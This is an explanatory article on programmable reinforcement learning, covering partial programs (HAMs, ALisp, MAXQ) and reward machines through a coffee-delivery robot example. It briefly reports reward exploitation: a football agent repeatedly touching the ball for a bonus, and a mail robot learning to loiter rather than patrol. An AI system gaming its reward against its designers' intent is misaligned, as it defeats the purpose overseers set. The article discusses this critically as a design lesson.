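# Programmable reinforcement learning and reward machines: how designers encode task structure for learning agents

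## What reinforcement learning is and why a designer would supply task structure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward.

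Designers usually know much more about a task than the numerical reward conveys, such as what its stages are, which steps must come before others, and which events ruin an attempt. Programmable reinforcement learning is a loose name for methods that let designers write this knowledge in a form a learning algorithm can use.

The example throughout is a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to the office without breaking any decorations. It moves across an office floor divided into square cells, going one cell north, south, east or west at each step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same office grid as its running example. The robot picks up coffee by entering a cell that has some, delivers it by entering the office cell, and breaks a decoration by stepping on it. Breaking a decoration ends the attempt with no reward, delivering the coffee ends it with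 a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0.

### States, actions and values

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next step depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the office grid, the state is the robot's cell and the actions are the four moves.

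A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected discounted return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

so that a reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its face value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows what the discount does with a corridor of three cells and an exit at each end, where only the lower exit pays, and pays 1. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent sees value in nothing except the final step out. With $\gamma = 1$ an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer down to up, since it can always turn round and collect the same reward later. At $\gamma = 0.9$, going down from the middle is worth 0.9 and going up is worth 0.729, and the agent heads for the exit by the shortest way.

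Those last figures are Q-values. The Q-value $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. For an optimal policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties each one to the Q-values a step later:

$$q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} q^*(s',a')\right]$$

An agent that had these numbers would only need to pick the action with the highest one. It does not have them, and it does not know $p$ either, so it has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, the classic method for this, keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and changes one entry after each step:

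$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action from the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap the update closes. If the step ends the episode, the new estimate is just $r$. To keep exploring, the agent commonly uses an ε-greedy rule, acting at random with a small probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest current estimate. When the estimates are stored in a table, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy provided the learning rate meets the usual conditions and the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair.

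### Off-policy and on-policy learning

The update above takes a maximum over next actions, so it does not depend on which action the agent actually takes next. The experience can therefore come from a random policy, an older version of the current policy or a human demonstrator. Methods that allow this are called off-policy. On-policy methods need data from the same policy they are evaluating and improving. *Learning to Play* (2026) says that an on-policy agent estimates the value of the policy it is following, while an off-policy agent estimates the value of the best policy, regardless of which one it is following.

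The practical gain is reuse, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. An off-policy agent can keep its past steps, each stored as state, action, reward and next state, in a memory known as a replay buffer, and learn from random samples of it many times over. Four algorithms come up again and again in work on task structure:

- DQN (deep Q-network) replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, which it trains on samples from a replay buffer. It is off-policy.
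- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) adds a second network that outputs the action itself, so it can handle continuous actions such as motor torques. It is off-policy.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) learns a policy that chooses actions with some randomness, together with a Q-function. It is off-policy.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly, in the direction that raises expected return, using fresh data from that policy. It is on-policy.

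DQN uses a neural network and lacks tabular Q-learning's guarantee of converging to an optimal policy. For a designer, though, the distinction between off-policy and on-policy learning matters more, because some methods of supplying task structure generate training examples that the agent's own policy never produced. An off-policy learner can add these examples directly to its buffer, but an on-policy learner, by definition, cannot use them without modification.

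### Options: actions that take several steps

A designer may also want the agent to make decisions that cover several moves at once. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced options for this purpose. An option $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$ consists of a set of states where it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. In the paper's example, an option for opening a door may start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that always lasts one step.

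If the agent chooses only among a fixed set of options and runs each to its end, its decisions no longer arrive at regular intervals. The right model is then a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), in which an action may last several time steps. Sutton and colleagues proved that any MDP with a fixed set of options gives an SMDP, and Q-learning carries over with one change. If option $o$ starts in state $s$, lasts $k$ steps, collects discounted reward $r$ on the way and stops in $s'$, the update is

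$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

The discount is now $\gamma^k$ because $k$ steps have passed. For the office robot, "go to the coffee" and "go to the office" would be natural options, and a delivery that takes dozens of moves would then require only two decisions.

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a third of moves went in the wrong direction. They supplied eight options, each taking the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, agents with these options reached it much faster than agents with only single moves, even in the first episode. Then they moved the goal to the middle of a room. An agent with only the hallway options now did worse than the others in the long run, because none of its options ended at the goal and it could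 reach the goal only by chance on the way to a hallway. Agents with both hallway options and single moves still outperformed plain Q-learning, but by a smaller margin.

So the same eight options helped or hurt depending on where the goal was. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, find this pattern across the literature on hierarchical reinforcement learning, the field that developed around options. Structure from a human expert can improve exploration, learning and generalisation when it fits the problem, but a poor fit slows learning, and limiting the agent to a fixed set of options may rule out the best policy. An agent that chooses single actions can always express an optimal policy, but it may take far too long to find one.

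### Why the coffee task is hard to learn

The office task does not fit the model described so far. When the robot steps into the office from a neighboring cell, it earns 1 if it has already picked up coffee and 0 if it has not, even though the starting cell and the move are the same in both cases. Such a reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history and no function of the current cell and action can reproduce it.

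Q-learning with only the cell as its state goes wrong here in two ways. Its table has a single entry for "step into the office from next door", and that entry drifts towards an average of 1 and 0 that depends on how often the robot had coffee. The policy also has a single rule for each cell. In a corridor between the coffee and the office, the robot should walk one way before it has the coffee and the opposite way after, but a rule based only on the cell cannot produce both.

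Giving the agent a memory of what matters solves this problem. One extra bit, "has coffee", makes the reward Markovian again over pairs of cell and bit, but someone has to know to add that bit. Murphy describes two more general approaches. An agent can take the last $k$ observations as its state, which fails if it got the coffee more than $k$ steps ago. It can also use a recurrent neural network, which can in principle summarize the whole past but has to learn what to keep. The problem is worse for tasks stated in ordinary language. In Murphy's example from the video game Minecraft, a single frame may not reveal whether the agent has managed to "shear the sheep to obtain wool".

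Even with memory, the robot still faces a sparse reward, which is zero for almost every state and action. At the start all its estimates are equal, so it wanders at random. Suppose a random walk has a one in ten chance of reaching coffee before it hits a decoration, and the same chance of then reaching the office before it hits one. (The true odds depend on the map.) Then one episode in a hundred earns a reward. Adding another errand with the same odds, such as collecting the mail on the way, makes it one in a thousand. Each added stage multiplies the wait for the first success, and until then the robot learns nothing about what it should do, even though it may have reached the coffee many times.

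The agent learns little even from its first success, because the Q-learning update changes only the entry for the final step into the office. The step before that gains value on some later visit, and the one before it on a later visit still, until value has spread back along the route to the coffee and from there to the start. A replay buffer speeds this up by letting the algorithm reuse stored steps, but only once the buffer contains a success.

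One obvious remedy is to give the robot a bonus for picking up the coffee, but the designer must choose the bonus carefully. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Potential-based shaping, a particular form of bonus, avoids this problem because it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The designer still has to decide which states deserve a bonus, which again requires knowledge of the stages of the task.

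### Where a designer can put the knowledge

Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that in most applications this knowledge already exists in written form. It is reasonable to assume that the agent does not know the transition probabilities, since often nobody does, but "someone must program those reward functions". Code that gives a reward of 1 for a coffee delivery, for example, has to check whether the agent has coffee, whether it is at the office and whether it has broken any decorations. The agent can usually query that code for the current reward but cannot read it, so it spends thousands of episodes rediscovering conditions that its designer already wrote down.

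This argument is good, but it applies best when the reward comes from explicit rules. It applies less well when the reward comes from, say, a model trained on human ratings, which contains no list of stages to expose. A designer who does know the structure can put it in several places.

One way to supply task structure is to constrain the agent's behaviour. The designer writes part of the agent's program, for instance "go to some coffee cell, then go to the office", and leaves the individual moves to learning. This shrinks the set of policies the agent has to search. But if the program excludes the best route, as in the four rooms example, the agent cannot learn that route however long it trains.

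The designer can instead put the structure in the reward, without restricting what the robot does. A reward machine splits the task into stages, such as before and after the robot gets the coffee, with a rule for the reward in each stage. The learning algorithm is given the current stage and what would move the robot to the next.

The structure can also go into the policy's input. The policy's network receives an instruction along with its view of the grid. The instruction may be a program or a logical formula equivalent to "coffee, then office, and never a decoration". A single network can train on many instructions, and designers hope it will then carry out new ones without further training.

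Finally, the designer can describe the task in a formal language that isn't tied to any particular learning algorithm. The designer might specify what the actions do, which events earn reward, and which sub-policies are likely to help. Each algorithm would then use whatever parts of the description it can.

In practice these places overlap. An agent with a reward machine still needs the current stage as part of its policy's input, for the same reason that the robot needed its "has coffee" bit. But the choice of place still affects what happens when the designer makes a mistake. A wrong program for behaviour can forbid the right actions, a wrong reward can reinforce the wrong ones, and an instruction that the policy has not learned to follow may have no effect.

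All four differ from methods whose learned policy is itself a program, although Klissarov and colleagues discuss both kinds under the heading of programmatic reinforcement learning. Some of the work they cover distils a trained neural network into a short program or decision tree that people can inspect or verify. That program is a product of learning, so it comes too late to help the agent find the coffee. With the designer's interfaces, the designer supplies the program, automaton or formula first, and learning starts from it. Some systems combine the two approaches by having a search procedure or a language model write a high-level program, which a learned low-level policy carries out. Such a program plays the same role for the low-level policy as one written by a designer.

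## Partial programs: the designer writes part of the agent's behaviour

The coffee robot's two-line program, "go to some coffee cell, then go to the office", is a partial program because it doesn't specify the individual moves. These gaps are called choice points, and reinforcement learning fills them in. Ronald Parr, Stuart Russell, David Andre and Bhaskara Marthi developed the approach in Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, starting in the late 1990s.

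Andre and Russell argue in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2000) that the most obvious prior knowledge to give an agent that learns behaviours is a partial description of the behaviour the designer wants, and that a program with gaps is the easiest way for people to express what they know. The main alternative at the time was to define subgoals, each with its own reward. Parr and Russell object in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (1998) that it can be hard to work out how much each subgoal is worth relative to the whole task. A partial program doesn't require these values. It limits what the agent may do, and the agent uses the original reward to choose among the behaviours that remain.

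### Hierarchical abstract machines

Parr and Russell's version of a partial program is the hierarchical abstract machine (HAM), a set of finite-state machines that can call one another. Each machine has four types of state:

- An action state performs an action in the environment.
- A call state runs another machine as a subroutine.
- A choice state has several possible successors, and the agent must learn which one to take.
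- A stop state ends the machine and returns control to its caller.

After an action or a call, the next machine state depends on the current one and on some features of the environment, possibly with some randomness. A very simple machine, "repeatedly choose right or down", rules out every policy that goes up or left. A designer can use the language to specify anything from no constraint to a complete solution.

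Parr and Russell tested their approach on a maze of about 3,600 states, with hallways full of obstacles. One move in five went at a right angle to the intended direction. Their program had three layers. The top layer chose one of four directions at each intersection or corner. The middle layer moved the robot along a hallway and, at each obstacle, chose among four strategies, two that backed away from it and two that followed its wall. The bottom layer carried out these strategies with single moves. Parr and Russell knew that wall-following would fail at obstacles with a hollow facing the robot, and that backing away always worked but could waste time. They did not know which strategy was best at each place in the maze, so they left the robot to learn this.

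### From program to decision problem

A partial program and an environment together form a new decision problem that standard methods can solve. Parr and Russell build this problem in four steps.

1. Pair each environment state with each machine state. Each pair is a joint state.
2. Where the machine is in an action state, the program fixes the action. The environment and the machine both move on, and the agent receives the environment's reward.
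3. Where the machine is in a choice state, the agent picks a successor. This changes only the machine state, takes no time and earns nothing.
4. Remove the joint states that the agent can never reach, and those where it has nothing to choose.

The joint decision problem keeps only the choice points. The number of steps between them varies, so the problem is an SMDP, as with options. Parr and Russell proved that an optimal policy for this SMDP gives the best policy for the original environment among all those the program allows, a property called hierarchical optimality. Policies that the program rules out may still be better.

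In the coffee task, the joint state also replaces the "has coffee" bit. It records which line of the program the robot is on, and the robot has no coffee on the first line but has it on the second. Parr and Russell's proof doesn't guarantee this benefit, because it assumes that the environment is already Markov. The benefit depends on the designer writing a program that tracks the right part of the history.

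The two-line program also leaves a choice at every move, so the last step removes very little. A designer who adds "in a corridor, keep walking until you reach a junction" removes all the corridor cells from the learning problem, and a walk down a corridor then counts as one decision.

The agent does not have to construct the SMDP explicitly, which would require knowing the transition probabilities. HAMQ-learning, Parr and Russell's variant of Q-learning, works directly on the choice points. After making choice $u$ at choice point $\omega$, the agent keeps two running totals, an accumulated reward $R$ that starts at 0 and an accumulated discount $B$ that starts at 1. Each step in the environment with reward $r$ changes them to

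$$R \leftarrow R + B\,r, \qquad B \leftarrow \gamma B$$

When the agent reaches the next choice point $\omega'$, it makes the same update as for options, with $R$ as the reward and $B$ in place of $\gamma^k$, and resets both totals:

$$Q(\omega,u) \leftarrow Q(\omega,u) + \alpha\left[R + B \max_{u'} Q(\omega',u') - Q(\omega,u)\right]$$

Suppose each move gives a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot takes three steps down a corridor before its next choice. After one step, $R$ is −1 and $B$ is 0.9. After two, $R$ is −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 and $B$ is 0.81. After three, $R$ is −1.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 and $B$ is 0.729. If the best choice at the new point has an estimated value of 10, the new estimate for the old choice is −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. With an old estimate of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, the entry becomes 3.29. This single update moves value back three steps, which would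 take ordinary Q-learning at least three updates.

Under the usual conditions on exploration and the learning rate, HAMQ-learning converges to the best choice at every choice point. In the maze, it needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level that plain Q-learning reached after 9,000,000. After 20,000,000 iterations, plain Q-learning had still not reached HAMQ-learning's final level. When Parr and Russell used the full model of the maze for planning, the partial program reduced the solution time from 4,544 seconds to 185, although constructing the smaller problem took another 866 seconds.

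The speedup was measured on one maze, with a program written by people who knew what the maze's obstacles looked like. Parr and Russell acknowledge that it reflects the knowledge they supplied. The iteration counts also leave out the work of writing the program's 37 machines.

### Parameters, interrupts, aborts and memory

Andre and Russell set out to reduce that labour. They compare writing HAMs to wiring up Boolean circuits, and their programmable HAMs add four features from ordinary programming languages.

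Parameters let a designer replace separate machines for walking north, south, east and west with a single `Walk(d)`, where `d` is the direction. Interrupts suspend the current activity when some condition becomes true, run a handler, and then resume it. Aborts do the same without resuming. Memory variables store facts for later use, such as where a piece of mail has to go.

Their test problem, Deliver-Patrol, needs all of these. A robot works in a building of similar rooms, each five cells by five, with furniture to avoid. It collects mail from a mail room and delivers it, and it can earn occasional rewards by patrolling four locations, A, B, C and D. It has to recharge its battery before it is stranded and clean its camera lens before it crashes. It can move slowly, or move fast and risk a collision. In the original HAM language, the designer would have to insert a check for a dirty lens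 after every state of every machine, but with interrupts the designer writes it once, at the top level.

The programmable version needed 9 machines, compared with 63 for an equivalent HAM. For the earlier maze, Andre and Russell reduced the 37 machines to 7. These savings help the person writing the program but not the learner, because equivalent programs in the two languages produce the same choice points and the same speedup.

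The program's constraints help the agent learn by leaving it fewer decisions to make and fewer alternatives at each. Deliver-Patrol has 38,400 states, and ordinary Q-learning has to estimate eight Q-values for each, or 307,200 in total. The program reduces this to 15,800 Q-values, about two for each of 7,816 choice points. In Andre and Russell's experiments, an agent with the program learned far faster than one without it.

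### The robot that learned to loiter

Andre and Russell wrote the Deliver-Patrol program assuming that the robot should patrol whenever it had no mail to deliver. But under the rewards they had chosen, the penalty for late mail was so large that the best policy was to wait in the mail room until mail arrived.

The robot learned to wait without violating the program. The patrol routine called a navigation routine, `Nav`, with a destination such as A, but `Nav` left the route open, and the robot learned route choices that kept it in the mail room. The designers intended `Nav` to mean "go to this place", but it only determined which choices were available to the learning algorithm and when the routine would end.

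Andre and Russell then restricted the program so that the robot could not loiter. `Nav` now only navigated, and the robot learned a suboptimal policy.

Whether the loitering counts against partial programs depends on what the designer wanted. If the reward was right, the assumption that the robot should patrol was a mistake, and the looser program let the robot correct it. If the building needed patrolling for a reason the reward left out, the tighter program was better even though it scored worse. The program does not show which is the case, because it constrains the structure of the behaviour without stating what patrolling is for. Andre and Russell conclude that structure leaves an agent more freedom than subgoals do but can lead to surprises, so designers should watch what the agent learns and revise the program, as in ordinary debugging. That is feasible for one robot in a small simulated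 building, where a person can see that it never leaves the mail room. It would be harder where the unexpected behaviour is rare or difficult to recognise.

### ALisp and the three parts of a Q-value

The next step was to write partial programs in a full programming language. ALisp, which Andre and Russell (2002) present in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, is essentially the language Lisp with added commands for leaving choices open. Its standard example is a taxi on a grid, and in simplified notation the program looks like this:

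```
serve():
    p = CHOOSE(waiting passengers)
    navigate(location of p)
    pick up p
    navigate(destination of p)
    drop off p

navigate(place):
    until the taxi is at place:
        move in CHOOSE(north, south, east, west)
```

The joint state now pairs the environment state with the program's current line, its variables and its stack of unfinished subroutine calls. The rest of the theory is unchanged.

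A program with subroutines also makes it possible to break up each Q-value. In ALisp, the value of choice $u$ in joint state $\omega$ is a sum of three parts:

$$Q(\omega,u) = Q_r(\omega,u) + Q_c(\omega,u) + Q_e(\omega,u)$$

$Q_r$ is the expected reward while $u$ is running. $Q_c$ is the expected reward from then until the current subroutine finishes. $Q_e$, the exit value, is the expected reward after that. Suppose the taxi is one move from its passenger, the passenger's destination is seven moves further on, every action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery adds 20 and ends the episode. When the taxi chooses to move towards the passenger, $Q_r$ is −1 for the move and $Q_c$ is 0, because the move completes `navigate`. $Q_e$ is 20 for the delivery minus 9 for the pickup, seven moves and drop-off, which is 11, so the total is 10.

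The split is useful because each part depends on different facts. For a choice of direction, $Q_r$ is the same everywhere, and $Q_c$ depends only on where the taxi is and where it is heading. The passenger's final destination affects neither, so the agent can use the same small table for every trip to the same place. Leaving out irrelevant facts in this way is called state abstraction.

$Q_e$ depends on far more, including every passenger the taxi may serve later. But `navigate` always ends with the taxi at its target and everything else unchanged, so the exit value is the same for all four directions, at least without discounting. The agent can therefore ignore it when choosing a direction. It still needs the exit value when choosing a passenger, because that choice determines where in the city the taxi ends up. ALisp keeps hierarchical optimality because it drops information only where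 this doesn't affect the ranking of choices.

The argument breaks down easily. If the taxi has a fuel gauge, different routes leave it with different amounts of fuel, and `navigate` no longer has a single exit state. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, offer a more general solution. Instead of learning $Q_e$ directly, the agent learns the probability of each exit state $\omega'$ and combines it with the value that the calling routine assigns to that state:

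$$Q_e(\omega,u) = \sum_{\omega'} P_e(\omega'|\omega,u)\,V(\omega')$$

A subroutine needs exit probabilities only for variables that its choices can affect and that matter to its caller. For example, a taxi driver who owns shares can ignore share prices when deciding whether to turn left. In one experiment, city-wide traffic changed after each passenger and sometimes triggered a toll. An agent that learned to predict the values of all the variables on exit had trouble learning which passengers to pick. An agent also given the information that the choice of passenger did not affect traffic learned as fast as it had in a city without traffic.

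The designer has to supply that information as well as the program. In some cases, the method also cannot be both exact and compact. For example, if traffic changes at every step and the taxi can take a fast but dangerous road, the best route depends on the traffic expected later, even though traffic does not affect how the taxi moves.

### MAXQ and recursive optimality

MAXQ, which Thomas Dietterich developed in the same period, does not use the exit value. In his *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), the designer again divides the task into subtasks, but defines each one by a condition for when it ends and, optionally, a pseudo-reward for the states in which it may end. The agent uses the pseudo-reward only during learning. Within a subtask, it considers the reward while the chosen action runs and the reward from then until the subtask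 is complete, which correspond to $Q_r$ and $Q_c$, but ignores any reward after that.

The resulting policy is recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it. It may not be hierarchically optimal, that is, the best overall policy that the hierarchy allows. In Dietterich's example, a robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. Each move gives a reward of -1. Two doors connect the rooms, and the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The subtask "leave the room" ends at either door with a pseudo-reward of 0, so the robot takes the nearer door. From some cells near the lower door, the route to the goal through the upper door would be shorter overall.

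Pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 for the two doors would solve the problem, but the designer would have to know these values in advance. Parr and Russell raised the same objection to subgoals. Dietterich also reports that designers can easily make mistakes in the ending conditions. If the robot can also move west and the right-hand subtask ends whenever it reaches the goal or leaves the room, the robot may walk back and forth between the rooms forever.

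In return, the agent can learn each subtask without knowing what called it. It can then reuse one navigation policy for every purpose and apply state abstraction widely, which Dietterich considers essential to MAXQ's speed. With state abstraction, MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning, but without it, MAXQ did about as well as HAMQ-learning or worse.

Recursive optimality loses more reward in some tasks than in others. Marthi and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner in a taxi world with two passengers and 15,552 states. The recursively optimal one learned a slightly worse policy because it counted the fare but not the long trip back, so it took generous passengers to remote places too often. A designer could reasonably accept a loss of that size in exchange for simpler learning. The loss would be larger in a task where finishing one stage badly ruins the next.

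### Several programs at once

A single partial program is awkward for an agent that controls several things at once, such as a team of players. Marthi, Russell and colleagues (2005), in *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, extended ALisp to programs with several threads, each controlling one part of the agent, and applied the resulting language, Concurrent ALisp, to a complex computer game. Three players who can each move in four directions already have 64 joint choices, but the paper's algorithms can remain efficient even when the number of joint choices grows exponentially.

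Bai, Russell and Chen (2017), in *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Keepaway*, show how the threads stay synchronised in a simulated football task where three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers for as long as possible. All three keepers run the same partial program. When one reaches a choice point, the others wait, and if several are at choice points together, they make one joint choice using a shared table of values.

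Such programs often make several choices in a row while nothing changes on the pitch. For example, a keeper decides to pass, then picks a teammate, then picks a speed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* (Bai and Russell, 2017) uses the fact that no time passes and no reward arrives between these choices. The value of "pass" therefore equals the value of the best teammate choice that follows, so the agent can calculate it and has to learn only the value of the last choice in the chain.

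They compared this algorithm, HAMQ-INT, with earlier ones. In the taxi task, HAMQ-learning did better than MAXQ early in training, partly because its program already fixed the order "navigate, then pick up", which MAXQ had to learn. HAMQ-INT did better still. In Keepaway, the main rival was a team that learned to choose among ready-made options, including a hand-written one for moving into open space. The keepers with partial programs had to learn that skill themselves, but they overtook the rival team after about 15 hours of training. HAMQ-INT gave the best results.

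This is better evidence than the maze, since Keepaway has continuous states, noisy actions and a rival that also had expert knowledge. The result came nearly twenty years after the original HAM paper. Bai and Russell say that, to their knowledge, Keepaway was the first application of HAMs to a very complex domain.

### What became of the idea

Partial programs do not need tables of Q-values. Parr and Russell noted in 1998 that function approximation would work on the joint problem and that gradient methods could tune the probabilities in a machine. The Keepaway agents used tile coding, a simple linear approximation, but a deep network could also make the decisions at the choice points. The public code for ALisp and Concurrent ALisp, *programmable-reinforcement-learning*, is written entirely in Common Lisp, which probably did not help the approach spread once most deep learning research had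 moved to Python.

Since 2020, researchers have taken up parts of the idea separately. *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks* (2023) also starts from partial robot programs with holes, but fills them by a search that uses a person's demonstration and a language model's estimate of which completion is most likely. The search does not use reward. Such a method looks for the program the user probably meant, so it would be unlikely to discover that loitering earns reward or to correct a designer who was wrong about patrolling.

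*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) keeps the other part of the original design, in which machines call one another and return when they finish. Its machines specify which events lead to reward, and the learner chooses the actions.

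## Reward machines: the designer writes the reward as an automaton

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that changes state when certain events happen in the environment and outputs the reward. Parr and Russell's hierarchical abstract machines are also finite-state machines, but unlike them, a reward machine never restricts what the agent does. Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

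Reward machines are based on the observation that someone has to program the reward anyway, so the agent may as well see the code. The designer writes this code as a finite-state machine, which the learning algorithm can query. For any stage of the task and any event, the machine gives the next stage and the reward, even if the agent is not in that stage at the time. Ordinary code, such as Python, would not help much because the algorithm cannot easily work out the task's stages from it.

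### The definition and the office machine

The designer first chooses a set $\mathcal{P}$ of events that the agent can detect. For the coffee task, these are reaching the coffee, reaching the office and stepping on a decoration. A labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ returns the set of events that occur when action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$.

In their later paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine as a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

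- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0$ is the one where the machine starts.
- $F$ is a set of terminal states, which end the task. It may be empty.
- $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$ is the next machine state if the machine is in $u$ and $\sigma$ is the set of true events.
- $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$ is the reward for that step, a single number.

In a full reward machine, $\delta_r(u)$ is a whole reward function over $s$, $a$ and $s'$, so the reward can depend on details that are not events. For example, a machine could penalize the robot for the energy each move uses, but only while the robot carries coffee.

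The coffee task needs a simple machine with two states and an end:

| Machine state | Events after the step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no coffee yet) | coffee, no decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | decoration | end | 0 |
| $u_0$ | anything else | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (has coffee) | office, no decoration | end | 1 |
| $u_1$ | decoration | end | 0 |
| $u_1$ | anything else | $u_1$ | 0 |

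Suppose the robot enters the office, leaves to get coffee and comes back. On the first visit the machine is in $u_0$, so entering the office counts as "anything else" and earns 0. Picking up the coffee moves the machine to $u_1$, so the same move into the same cell earns 1 on the second visit.

Machines can also branch and loop. The 2018 paper gives one for delivering both coffee and mail, with separate branches for collecting the coffee first and the mail first. Another gives the robot a reward of 1 each time it has visited A, B, C and D in order, and the machine then returns to its starting state.

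With the patrol machine, a designer could stop Andre and Russell's mail robot from loitering by raising the reward for each patrol round, without tightening the program. But the designer would then have to decide how much a round is worth compared with prompt mail delivery, which isn't necessary with a partial program.

### The product state

The reward depends on the robot's history, but only through the machine state. The agent can therefore treat each pair $\langle s,u \rangle$ of environment state and machine state as a single state, the product state. While the task is running, its transition probabilities are

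$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s'|s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the reward for a simple machine is $\delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'))$. Both depend only on the current pair and the action, so the product is an ordinary MDP. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy over these pairs has the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original task. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore be used, and one that is guaranteed to find an optimal policy for an MDP will find one here too.

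On a floor of 100 cells, the coffee task has 200 nonterminal product states, since each cell is paired with one of two machine states that record whether the agent has coffee. If the environment itself is Markov, the machine state, unlike the current line of a partial program, is guaranteed to track the history that matters for the reward, because the machine computes the reward only from its own state and the latest step.

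The product does not make the reward less sparse. To learn faster, the agent needs an algorithm that uses the machine's transitions directly, for instance to generate counterfactual experience, define options or shape the reward.

### Rewards written in temporal logic

Researchers had attached rewards to histories long before reward machines. In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove specified rewards with formulas in a temporal logic that looks back over the past. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, adopt their scheme. A specification is a list of pairs $(r_k : \varphi_k)$, and after each step the agent receives $r_k$ for every formula $\varphi_k$ that its history $\tau$ satisfies:

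$$R(\tau) = \sum_k r_k \, \mathbf{1}[\tau \models \varphi_k]$$

For the coffee task, the formula must state that the robot is in the office, has been at the coffee and has never stepped on a decoration. It must also state that the robot was not in the office with coffee at any earlier time. A designer could easily forget this last condition, and the robot could then receive a reward of 1 repeatedly by staying in the office. In the reward machine, the terminal state prevents this.

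Linear temporal logic (LTL) looks forward instead. It adds operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, used it for a method called LPOPL, which came shortly before reward machines. They restricted it to co-safe formulas, meaning those that a finite run can satisfy for good. "Never step on a decoration" is not co-safe, because the robot could always break one later, but "no decoration until the office" is. With $c$ for coffee, $o$ for office, $d$ for decoration and $\mathsf{U}$ for "until", the coffee task becomes

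$$\neg d \;\mathsf{U}\; (c \wedge (\neg d \;\mathsf{U}\; o))$$

LPOPL rewrites the formula after every step so that it contains only what remains to be done, a technique known as progression. When the robot reaches the coffee, the formula simplifies to $\neg d \;\mathsf{U}\; o$. If the robot then steps on a decoration, the formula becomes false. If it reaches the office with the coffee, the formula becomes true and the robot earns 1. The remaining formula acts as the agent's memory, and the possible formulas correspond to the states of the office machine. Different tasks can also share a remaining formula. "Coffee, then office" and "mail, then office" both leave "office" after the first step, so LPOPL learns that part once for both.

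LPOPL gives a reward only when a task is complete, whereas a reward machine can give different amounts at different stages. LPOPL also works with only one language for specifying tasks, so anyone who wanted a similar method for regular expressions would have to develop it from scratch.

### One target for many languages

Camacho and colleagues proposed in 2019 using reward machines as a common form for translating other languages. Each language then needs only a translator, not its own learning algorithm, and a new algorithm for reward machines works for every language. The languages they list include regular expressions, several versions of LTL for finite runs, past temporal logic, and parts of TLA+ (a language for specifying concurrent systems) and Golog (a logic-based language for programming agents).

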